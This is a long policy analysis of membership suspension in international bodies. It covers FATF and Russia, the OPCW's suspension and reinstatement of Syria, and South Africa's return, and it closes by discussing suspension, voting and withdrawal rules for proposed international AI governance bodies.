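But she is wrong if she means that good ratings rule out blacklisting. FATF lets members nominate a country over a specific threat, which would be pointless if only poor ratings counted. Ukraine's difficulty is the review that follows a nomination, which examines weaknesses in the nominated country's laws and in how well they work. Ukraine therefore has to connect the arms trade to a failure of Russia's financial controls. Evidence that a Russian bank had paid a sanctioned North Korean company would do that. Missile shipments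 and the arrival of troops prove that the two governments cooperate, but do not show how the money moved.

FATF may have seen the same gap. One source told Reuters in October 2024 that members had postponed Ukraine's proposal in order to gather more evidence, according to Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024). TASS reported the outcome as a finding that there were "no objective reasons" to blacklist Russia. FATF announced no such finding, and members' failure to reach consensus does not mean that they cleared Russia.

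### Who opposed the listing, and why

Three sources told Reuters that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had rejected the proposal in October 2024, and two of the sources also named Brazil. FATF declined to comment. It debates listings in private, so outsiders have to infer the five governments' reasons.

Russian pressure is one possible reason the FATF did not list Russia. Bloomberg reported in The Japan Times (2023) that, before the June 2023 Plenary, Russia threatened to upend defence and energy deals with India and other countries unless they helped block a listing. The Wire's *Russia is putting pressure on India for support to block moves* reports that a Russian state agency urged India to oppose Ukraine "vocally". Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Lobbies Mexico, MidEast to Stave Off New FATF Restrictions* adds that Russia also approached Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Mexico and the United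 Arab Emirates. Bloomberg relied partly on officials from NATO countries, who had an interest in exposing the lobbying, but it had also seen documents.

Russia's lobbying shows that it feared a listing, but not that the lobbying changed anyone's mind. China, India and South Africa had their own reason to object, because a listing would have drawn them into putting financial pressure on Russia, which they had so far avoided. India, for example, would have had to tell its banks to scrutinise payments for Russian oil and weapons.

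Tom Keatinge, who studies financial crime at the Royal United Services Institute in London, wanted Russia on the blacklist for this reason. He told the Kyiv Independent that a listing would force banks and regulators in countries "bafflingly indifferent" to Russia's conduct to pay attention to the transactions they handled. The governments he hoped to reach could also block the decision, which is probably the main reason FATF could suspend Russia but not list it. Suspension had almost no effect on China and India, whereas a listing would have interfered with their trade.

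### What a listing would have done

The Bell's *Could Russia lose one of its last ties* said a 2023 blacklisting would likely sever Russia's last links to the global financial system. That claim was probably too strong, because FATF could have asked for extra checks without countermeasures, as it does with Myanmar. But research on the grey list suggests that even a mild listing can be expensive.

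Measuring the cost of grey-listing is difficult because FATF lists countries with weak controls, which would worry banks and investors anyway. Banks may also pull back during the review, before FATF announces anything. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to deal with these problems in two ways. They first estimated how much money would have entered each country around the time of its listing if FATF had not listed it, using machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for. By this method, grey-listing reduced inflows through banks and capital markets by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP.

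They also looked for a sudden change on the date FATF published its decision, since a country's laws and economy rarely change overnight. They found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, while outflows changed less. When FATF removed a country from the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, probably because correspondent relationships between banks take longer to rebuild than to end.

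In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) also found a large fall in inflows. Collin and colleagues, whose 2016 work Lagarda and Verastegui review, used monthly data from the SWIFT payments network and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. By contrast, Kudrle (2009) found no systematic effect on 38 tax havens, and Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no consistent effect on foreign bank lending in 126 countries. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute these results to the use of annual data, which can hide a short, sharp change. That is plausible, but banks also buy detailed information about individual clients, so a warning about a whole country may add little to what they already know.

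Listing also seems to change laws. Political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors do much of FATF's enforcement by restricting capital to countries it lists. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she adds that banks in a listed country lose business abroad and lobby their own government for new laws.

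None of these results applies directly to Russia. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest effects in emerging and developing economies that were open to trade and foreign capital. Sanctions had already cut Russia off from much Western finance, so a listing would mainly have threatened its remaining links with China, India and the Gulf. Morse's mechanism might have led Russia to adopt better rules on crypto-assets sooner, since Russian bankers want them for their own reasons. Bankers seem much less likely to persuade the government to stop buying weapons from North Korea.

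### The credibility of the list

Banks use FATF's lists partly because they regard them as technical judgements. If FATF had listed a country with good ratings on 37 of 40 Recommendations, every government on the grey list could have asked why its own ratings mattered. The governments that opposed the listing might also have told their banks to ignore it. FATF cannot force them to comply, and once some members openly disregard one listing, others may start choosing which listings to follow.

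Leaving Russia off FATF's lists is also awkward. The grey list includes Nepal and South Sudan, so a bank that relied on it would conclude that both needed closer attention than Russia, which trades arms with North Korea. Marchenko, the Ukrainian finance minister, warned before the October 2024 Plenary that failing to challenge Russia would weaken the foundations of the financial system. FATF had announced that same week that it wanted its lists to focus on the countries posing the greatest risk.

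Refusing to blacklist Russia was defensible on the published evidence, because the ratings did not support a listing and Ukraine had not publicly traced the payments. FATF's failure to say whether it ever opened a review of Russia, or what any review found, is much harder to defend. FATF could examine one narrow question, such as whether Russian banks handle payments for sanctioned North Korean companies, and publish its findings. China or India could still block a listing, but they would have to do so despite a published finding. Without one, Russian officials can present each refusal as clearing Russia, and Ukraine can present it as the result of blackmail.

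### The European Union acts alone

The European Union could list Russia under its own law without China's or India's consent. In July 2025 the European Commission committed to review, by the end of the year, any country that FATF had suspended but not listed, according to its *Commission adds Russia to list of high-risk jurisdictions* (2025). Russia was the only such country. Members of the European Parliament had repeatedly asked the Commission to blacklist Russia, which FATF would not do, according to RBC-Ukraine's *EU to blacklist Russia over money laundering* (2025).

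The European Commission listed Russia on 3 December 2025 under Article 9(2) of the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, which lets it identify countries whose weak controls threaten the EU's financial system. The listing, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 9 January 2026 and took effect on 29 January. Russia fitted none of the EU's existing categories, so the Commission created one for suspended FATF members that are on neither FATF list.

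Banks and other regulated firms in the EU must now apply extra checks to business involving Russia. Organisations that manage EU funds generally cannot start new operations with entities based there. These duties resemble what FATF asks for in Myanmar's case, but they do not bind the Chinese and Indian banks that Keatinge had in mind.

The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) gives three reasons for listing Russia. Russia's financial intelligence unit answers directly to the president and lacks independence. Recent reforms have made it harder to find out who really owns Russian companies. Russia does not regulate crypto-assets as FATF's standards require.

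Only the crypto complaint matches a poor rating in Russia's latest FATF-approved review. The Commission says Russia no longer meets standards on company ownership that the December 2023 report rated it compliant or largely compliant with. Russia's rules may have worsened since then, and the reviewers may have been too generous. But the Commission had set itself a deadline for Russia alone, while members of parliament were demanding a listing. It also called its assessment "prima facie", meaning a first look at the available evidence. Outsiders have some reason to wonder whether it would have treated a friendlier country the same way.

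The memorandum also discusses Russia's ties with North Korea at length. These ties were the strongest part of Ukraine's case, but the Commission could not use them as a legal ground when the EU listed Russia, because the 2015 directive does not cover the financing of weapons programmes. The EU law that will cover it applies only from July 2027.

The EU has now linked suspension and listing, which FATF's President had called "independent processes". In the memorandum, the Commission argues that a country suspended for gross violations of FATF's core principles is likely to pose a greater threat to the EU's financial system. Governments that accepted Russia's suspension in 2023 as a matter of who attends meetings may be more reluctant to suspend another member now that suspension can lead to extra checks on a country's payments. If FATF lifted the suspension, Russia would no longer fit the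 category the EU created for it, and the Commission would need another basis for keeping it on the list, even if none of the three weaknesses had improved.

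## Restoring a member and judging whether suspension worked

FATF has kept Russia suspended since 2023 without saying what Russia would have to do to return. When OPCW members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, they listed three conditions for restoring them and named the official who would report on Syria's progress. They restored those rights in July 2026, although Syria had not met all the conditions, because rebels had overthrown the government that broke the rules and the new government was letting inspectors in.

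### How a suspension ends

Members who suspend a state can decide in advance who may restore it, by what majority, on what evidence, and whether its rights return all at once or in stages. If the charter leaves these questions open, as the IAEA Statute does, members may have to improvise years later.

Whether a suspension continues or ends when members can't agree matters as much as the majority required to decide. Suppose 120 members vote and a decision needs two-thirds, or 80 votes. If the suspension lasts until members vote to lift it, 41 members can keep the state out. A suspension that expires after two years unless renewed is more favourable to the suspended state, because 41 members can then block renewal.

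Members can judge the evidence of compliance themselves or rely on a finding by the body's own experts. An expert finding makes it harder for governments to add new demands once the state has complied, but it also ties them to the original conditions, which may no longer fit if circumstances change.

Returning rights in stages rewards a government for each step it takes. FATF took away Russia's rights in stages and could return them the same way, perhaps by readmitting Russian officials to meetings before giving them a say over standards. But each stage needs a new decision, and opponents can refuse each time.

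### Why the OPCW suspended Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under Western pressure over poison gas attacks in its civil war. It declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of them. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration and had raised 26 issues since 2014. They had resolved seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

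In 2018 OPCW members created a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 the team reported on three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in one week of March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a group that documents abuses in the war, points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that if Syria had sarin to drop in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed its whole programme.

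On 9 July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

1. Declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used in the three attacks.
2. Declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and the facilities that produced them.
3. Resolve all the outstanding issues with its original declaration.

Syria did none of them. On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's Conference of all members suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted with Syria. Abstentions did not count, so the motion needed two-thirds of the other 102 votes, or 68. Its supporters made up 45 per cent of the 193 members. The OPCW had never imposed such a penalty on a member before, according to Newsday.

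Diplomat Magazine reported that Syria could no longer vote in the OPCW's Conference or Council, run for a Council seat or serve as an officer of the organisation. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its duties. The Conference would restore its rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures.

These were good conditions for a suspension because they concerned the OPCW's own work, an expert official would report on them, and Syria knew what it had to do. President Bashar al-Assad's government ignored them. When it fell in December 2024, more than three and a half years later, Syria had still not declared its full programme, according to the OPCW (2024). The government had gassed its own citizens to stay in power, and it was never likely to hand over the evidence to regain its vote in the OPCW.

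The Arab League, which suspended Syria in 2011 over its violence against protesters, readmitted Assad's government in May 2023 although he had conceded almost nothing. The OPCW's members kept Syria's vote suspended. Their three written conditions may have helped, since anyone who wanted to restore the vote would have had to explain why none had been met. But Western governments also had more influence in the OPCW than in the Arab League, and few of them wanted to reconcile with Assad.

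### Syria's rights after Assad

The new government inherited Syria's duties and its suspension, because a change of government does not create a new state. It cooperated much more than Assad's government had. The Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began work the next month. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

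By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and interviewed former weapons experts. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, and the authorities gave them 37 boxes of documents. But the new government's control was far from complete. Its army had to investigate how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the inspectors already knew about.

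Syria could not meet the 2021 conditions quickly even with this cooperation, so members changed the procedure. In October 2025 the Council encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension if progress continued. In November the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The American delegate said at the same session that this was the first Conference in more than a decade to hear of meaningful progress, and credited the new government (Shampaine, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Nicole Shampaine at the Thirtieth Session*).

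| | Terms set in April 2021 | Terms used in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Conference of all members | Executive Council |
| Majority if there is no consensus | Two-thirds of those voting | 28 of 41 Council members |
| Evidence | Director-General's report that all three measures are complete | Any progress made |
| Rights returned | All together | All together |

The Council's majority is harder to reach, but the Council could act in July, while the Conference's next regular session was in November.

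On 9 July 2026, exactly six years after the original 90-day demand, the Council restored all of Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open, but Syria had amended its declaration on 15 June to add facilities and munitions that Assad's government had hidden. The Council also approved a plan to destroy some of these weapons, as well as agreements to monitor two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs.

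#### Was it too early?

The strict reading of the 2021 decision would have kept Syria suspended, perhaps for years. Its conditions were designed for a government that knew the answers and was hiding them. The new authorities had to search for old weapons, find the people who had made them and read thousands of pages of records they had not written. They also lacked equipment and trained staff. Withholding Syria's vote would not supply the missing information, equipment, staff or money. Abdulghany reports that the Director-General put the additional needs for 2027 at about 12.3 million euros.

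The objection is that members replaced a test everyone could check with one that almost any state could pass, since a suspended government can nearly always point to some progress. The Conference tried to limit the damage by declaring that its decision "does not create any precedent for the future", but the next suspended state will surely cite the decision.

Members were right to let Syria back but could have worded the new test better. They could have asked for an amended declaration, access to suspected sites and an approved destruction plan. Syria had provided most of this by July, so setting these conditions in November would not have delayed its return and would have made the precedent much less dangerous. Members could also have restored Syria's vote but made it wait to stand for the Council, which supervises the inspections in Syria. The risk of Syria influencing its own inspections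 is fairly small, though, because one member in 41 cannot decide much and other governments can decline to elect it.

Syria has kept cooperating since it regained its rights. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, the state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Less than five months is a short test, but so far there is no sign that Syria cooperated only to get its vote back.

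### South Africa returns

South Africa's return in the 1990s was quicker, and most organisations did not wait to see how its new government behaved.

| Organisation | Position under apartheid | Return |
|---|---|---|
| FAO | Gave notice to leave in 1963 | Readmitted in November 1993 |
| ILO | Left in 1966 | Rejoined in May 1994 |
| WHO | Vote suspended in 1964 | Rights restored in May 1994 |
| ITU | Barred from meetings from 1965 | Exclusion lifted in May 1994 |
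| UPU | Expelled in 1979 | Readmitted in August 1994 |
| IAEA | Lost its Board seat in 1977 | Back on the Board in 1995 |

The FAO was the only agency in the table to readmit South Africa before the country's first free election in April 1994. F. W. de Klerk was still president, but the parties had agreed on an election date, and Nelson Mandela had asked other governments in September 1993 to lift economic sanctions. For the other agencies, the end of apartheid and the change of government came so close together that it is hard to tell which led to readmission.

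South Africa's case at the IAEA better separates technical compliance from political acceptance. The country had lost its seat on the Board but had not been suspended from the agency. De Klerk's government joined the NPT in 1991 and dismantled South Africa's nuclear weapons, and by September 1993 inspectors had found no sign that it was hiding nuclear material. This answered the nuclear complaint, but South Africa regained its seat only after Mandela's government took office. That makes sense because it had lost the seat when its neighbours would not accept the white government as Africa's representative, however many plants it opened to inspectors.

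Both requirements can be fair, but they create different incentives. A government can meet a demand to open a plant or pass a law and remain in power. The ITU's 1989 resolution excluded South Africa until it eliminated apartheid, which in practice meant until its rulers accepted an election they were bound to lose. Members may be right to demand this when the system of government is the offence, but they should not expect the penalty alone to achieve it, and they lose a way to reward smaller improvements.

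South Africa changed its nuclear conduct before its government changed, while in Syria a new government made the change of conduct possible. Neither suspension from a technical body nor the threat of it removed the government in either country.

### What the statistics cover

Two histories cannot show how often suspension works. The broadest data come from *Exit from International Organizations*, by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2025). They study voluntary withdrawals and suspensions together, across 534 organisations, 198 states and a century, according to UNU-CPR's *Episode 10*, a United Nations University podcast. Their subtitle describes exit as "costly negotiation", in which a state leaves, or the other members force it out, to get something changed.

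Withdrawals are rarer than recent headlines suggest. In a 2019 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year.

Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Incidences of Membership Suspension*, counted 13 suspensions in five regional organisations between 1991 and 2014, ten of them in the African Union and its predecessor. The Arab League had two, the Organization of American States had one, and the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had none.

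Suspension counts depend partly on each organization's rules, so a tenfold difference does not show that African governments behaved ten times worse than American ones. The African Union bars governments that take power unconstitutionally, so a coup normally leads to suspension. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values, so a single ally can block suspension.

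Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also examined why organisations with democratic commitments suspend some members that break those commitments but not others. They concluded that fellow members protect geopolitically important states, especially those with large oil reserves, and that institutional rules matter too. The technical bodies fit this pattern fairly well. The United States protected Israel at the IAEA, and Russia's position as a leading nuclear supplier helps protect its seat on the Board.

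#### What counts as the desired change

Whether suspension is followed by the desired change depends heavily on how researchers define that change. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras in July 2009, after soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya. It readmitted the country in 2011, after an election and a deal that let Zelaya come home, though not as president. The African Union suspended Egypt after the coup of July 2013 and readmitted it a year later, after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won a presidential election. Both suspensions were followed by success if success means holding an election, but not if it means reversing the coup.

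The date of a state's return is an even worse measure of whether suspension worked. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023, although Assad had changed very little. Members sometimes restore a state because they are tired of excluding it.

#### Why the numbers can mislead

Even with a good definition, researchers cannot simply compare suspended states with other states. If members shield powerful countries, the suspended ones will tend to be weaker and more dependent on their neighbours. A high success rate among them would be weak evidence of how suspension could affect Russia.

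Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the governments most willing to compromise give in when threatened and are never suspended. FATF threatened to suspend Austria and Turkey, and both changed their laws in time. It suspended Russia, which has not done what FATF wanted. A data set of FATF suspensions would therefore show no successes in one case, while one that included threats would show two in three.

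A suspended state is usually under several pressures at once. Syria's new government wanted to rebuild relations with the West, and the OPCW vote was a small part of that. On 8 July 2026, the day before the vote, the US administration sent Congress its decision to stop designating Syria a state sponsor of terrorism. Nobody could tell from the dates alone whether Syria amended its declaration that June to regain its OPCW rights, to improve relations with Washington, or because it wanted to be rid of the weapons.

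Suspension may also cause some of the other pressures on a member, so their effects are hard to separate statistically from its own. The European Union created a new category of high-risk country for Russia because FATF had suspended it. If that listing eventually changed Russian policy, a researcher who controlled for EU measures would miss part of the suspension's effect, and one who ignored them would overestimate it.

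Researchers could compare similar violations in organisations with different voting rules, since one state may escape a penalty under a strict rule while another receives it under a looser one. But organisations with strict rules may differ from the others in other ways too. Russia's invasion of Ukraine allows a cleaner comparison, because many organisations had to respond to the same conduct by the same state. Burmester and von Borzyskowski, in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, study why their responses differed. Researchers can't use that comparison to tell which exclusion influenced Russia, however, because all of them put pressure on the same government at once.

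#### When the suspended state leaves

A suspended state may decide it has little reason to stay. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger over coups, and all three left in January 2025. North Korea left the IAEA three days after the agency cut off its assistance. South Africa left the FAO and the ILO under pressure but stayed in the IAEA, and Syria stayed in the OPCW.

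Losing a member rarely threatens an organisation's survival. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that there is a general link between withdrawal and an organisation's death, because on average no single member is critical and the others may draw closer together. This average is less reassuring for a technical body, whose work can depend on particular members. The IAEA would survive losing almost any state, but it might lose access to the plants it most needs to inspect.

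### Success at what?

Members suspend a state for several reasons, and the same suspension can succeed by one and fail by another.

**Changing conduct** is the aim most people have in mind and the hardest to achieve. Suspension did not change Syria's conduct while Assad was in power. It might have slightly encouraged his successors to cooperate, but they had much larger reasons to do so. Threats work better when they come with a narrow demand and a deadline, as Turkey's law against terrorist financing suggests.

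**Protecting the body's work** does not require the state to change. As soon as Russia was suspended, FATF's members could discuss sanctions evasion without Russian officials in the room. The OPCW gained less by this standard, since Syria had only one vote among 193 and could obstruct inspectors just as well without it. But barring Syria from office did prevent an embarrassment like the one in May 2018 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva whose presidency rotates alphabetically among members. When Syria's turn came, weeks after a suspected gas attack near Damascus, the American ambassador walked out in protest.

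A suspension meant to **express condemnation** succeeds or fails mostly on the day of the vote. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls Syria's suspension largely symbolic but also a political signal about breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Eighty-seven governments voted for the suspension, though 49 voted against it or abstained. A failed vote can send the wrong signal, which is why the African group at the IAEA postponed the question of South Africa rather than lose a vote on it.

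**Deterring others** is the aim with the weakest evidence, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. Ukraine and several Western governments have accused Russia of using chemical agents in Ukraine since 2022. If they are right, Syria's suspension did not deter Russia, which had voted against it and might reasonably have expected enough support from other states to avoid the same penalty. The suspension may still have influenced a weaker government with fewer allies.

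When to restore a member also depends on the aim of the suspension. If members want to change a state's conduct, they should restore its rights promptly once it complies, or the next government they threaten will see no point in complying. If they want to protect the body's work, they can readmit the state as soon as its officials no longer endanger that work, even if it has made no amends. If they want to condemn the state's conduct or deter others, they have reason to make it wait.

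Making Syria wait longer would have punished the people who overthrew Assad for what Assad did. Abdulghany stresses that restoring the state's rights did not clear anyone of criminal responsibility for the attacks, and OPCW investigators are still trying to identify the perpetrators. Prosecuting them would condemn the attacks, and might deter others, more effectively than keeping the new government from voting.

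## Writing suspension rules for an international AI body

OPCW members could suspend Syria because negotiators had put that power in the Chemical Weapons Convention decades earlier, with no particular offender in mind. Governments that set up an international body for AI could do the same. So far, people who propose such bodies have worked out in some detail what inspectors should look at, but have given less thought to how members should treat a state they want to punish.

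### Proposals since 2023

*International governance of civilian AI*, an August 2023 report by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, suggested certifying jurisdictions. An international organisation would check whether each government regulated AI to an agreed standard, much as FATF, ICAO and the IMO check governments and leave banks, airlines and shipping companies to national regulators. Other states would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country specialised chips.

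Certification resembles FATF's lists more than its membership decisions. A country would lose its certificate because its regulation was weak, and could keep its seat while it improved. But losing a certificate would be such a strong trade penalty that governments would be tempted to use it against a state whose AI regulation was good. Within two months of Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked FATF to blacklist Russia.

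*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), from the month before, uses the same three organisations as examples of bodies that monitor governments. It also raises the possibility that countries with inadequate AI governance will lose access to powerful systems. Under Article 6 of another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an organisation to enforce the treaty.

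### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a much fuller text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some models had exceeded by 2025. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

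A government that suspects another of cheating would follow these steps:

1. It notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If it is still not satisfied, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours.
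3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

Scher and colleagues borrowed partly from Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its suspension power, and their articles on governance, disputes and withdrawal contain no power to expel a party either. This makes some sense, because most parties would have few rights in the organisation to lose. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and amend the treaty, while other parties could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The main benefit of joining would be permission to run large numbers of AI chips under supervision.

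Under the draft, a state could therefore lose its chips, a penalty that would matter to it, but remain a party with all its duties to inspectors.

Its weakness is that the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. These articles make no exception for a Council member under suspicion. FATF had a similar problem with Russia. But under MIRI's draft, a party with "credible evidence" could take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, which would review them afterwards. Parties should normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first, but the United States and China both have vetoes there. A serious dispute between the two could move quickly from a blocked finding to sanctions and then to force.

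Article III of an earlier draft of the treaty set up an elected Council with one vote for each member. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so no single state could block one. Scher and colleagues attribute the change to geopolitical realities. They are probably right that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a treaty that let smaller states outvote it on inspections, but the revised Council cannot act against the two states that matter most.

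#### Leaving the treaty

MIRI's draft would make withdrawal unusually hard. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they could readily find, and that North Korea left the NPT despite the consequences. A government determined to leave might refuse to hand over its chips.

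They suggest stronger technical methods. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips, or manufacturers could build in locks that need regular approval from several governments. These methods would not rely on the departing state's cooperation, but a government would have to trust its rivals not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

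A state can also stop carrying out a treaty without withdrawing from it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares an AI agreement with the strategic nuclear weapons treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The 1991 treaty allowed a country to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, without withdrawing, and accused the United States of non-compliance. An AI treaty should make clear that a government that suspends its own participation is in breach as soon as it turns inspectors away. Otherwise, governments could easily avoid the notice period.

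### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai, is the closest thing to a general membership body for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of 38 founding members to ratify it. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

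WAICO's tasks include training, technical cooperation and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. The functions that Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists from the agreement do not include inspection. Any state may apply to join. All members sit on the Council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting. A member can withdraw with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

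Magliveras mentions no power to suspend or expel a member. If WAICO has none, a dissatisfied majority may be tempted to improvise, as majorities did at the ITU and the UPU. The voting rule could make that easy. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, so 18 votes could carry a decision even if nobody abstained. WAICO could also start with three members, who might adopt its rules of procedure, including any on credentials, before most signatories had a vote.

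The agreement also specifies that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). African governments relied on similar words in the IAEA's Statute when they tried to suspend South Africa. WAICO's members seem unlikely to use the phrase this way soon, since they include Russia, Iran and Myanmar.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is a good argument for including every country in a body that trains officials and shares technology, because excluding a government would mostly hurt people who need the help. It is less convincing if the body hands out dangerous technology or confidential research.

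The United Nations has two newer AI forums, neither of which inspects data centres: a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The panel is made up of individual experts and the dialogue is open to all UN members, so neither gives a state a separate membership that others could suspend.

### Which conduct should count?

Drafters could limit suspension to breaches of the body's own rules. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, which govern the bank's original lending arm, allow suspension only when a member fails to fulfil its obligations to the bank. With a similar clause, governments would know what they must do to stay in good standing, and inspectors would not lose access because of an unrelated dispute.

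The case for wider grounds for suspension is that drafters cannot foresee everything. A state that invades a neighbour may use its AI chips in the war, and other members may reasonably not want to sell it more chips. If the charter gives them no lawful way to respond, they may improvise a response outside its rules.

Drafters of an AI charter could leave conduct outside the body's remit to the United Nations, as ICAO's members did, or let members vote on such conduct but limit the consequences to leadership posts. A government at war with the member would probably find the second option too weak, but the member may stay in the organisation, as Russia has done after losing OPCW elections.

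### Who decides, and by what majority?

Requiring an expert finding before the vote would make governments argue about evidence. It would also give the accused state a specific problem to fix, as FATF's demands did for Turkey. But a state could finish training a forbidden model while the experts wrote their report, and the experts may be unable to reach a conclusion if the state keeps them out. Drafters can reduce both problems by setting short deadlines and making refusal of access a breach in itself.

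Each voting rule protects somebody different:

- **Consensus** reassures the most powerful states, which might not join otherwise. It needs an exception for the accused, and even then one ally can block a decision.
- **A simple majority** allows quick action, but a vote as close as the 41 to 40 against Israel's credentials will not persuade the losing side.
- **Two-thirds of those voting** requires broader agreement, though many abstentions can still let a minority of the membership decide.
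- **Two-thirds of all members** closes that gap, but then governments that stay away help the accused.

The World Bank can suspend a member only if a majority of its governors agree and they also hold a majority of the total votes. Larger shareholders have more votes. An AI body could similarly weight votes by computing capacity. That might keep the leading AI states inside, but it would give the most protection from suspension to the states whose data centres most need inspection.

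### What to withhold and what to keep

Taking away a state's vote is easy to do and to reverse. Withholding chips would hurt more, but the effect would be slow if the state already had a large stock, and it would depend on the few governments that control the supply. Companies can almost immediately cut off access to models they run on their own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are already available to download.

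Suspension should not cut off a state's access to safety research, because if the state keeps building powerful systems, everyone else has an interest in those systems being safe. The exception is research that would help it deceive inspectors.

Inspections should continue during a suspension, and the surest way to arrange this is through a separate agreement that does not depend on membership, as at the IAEA. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan, which accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The suspended state should also keep paying its dues and reporting its large training runs. Members should let it keep at least one valuable benefit at first, because a state that has already lost everything has little reason to let inspectors in.

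A World Bank member that remains suspended for a year automatically loses its membership unless the others restore it. That puts pressure on a borrower, but in an AI body it could release a dangerous state from its duties. It would be safer to let a suspension of voting rights expire after a fixed period unless members renew it, but to withhold chips until experts confirm that the state has corrected the breach. A member that opposed the original decision could then not restore the chips by blocking a renewal.

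### An illustration: 40 members and one invasion

In an invented example, an AI body has 40 members. One of them, which has a quarter of the members' combined computing capacity, invades a neighbour. It has kept all its AI commitments, and inspectors regularly visit its 30 large data centres.

| | Broad rules | Narrow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Any serious breach of international law | Breach of the body's AI rules |
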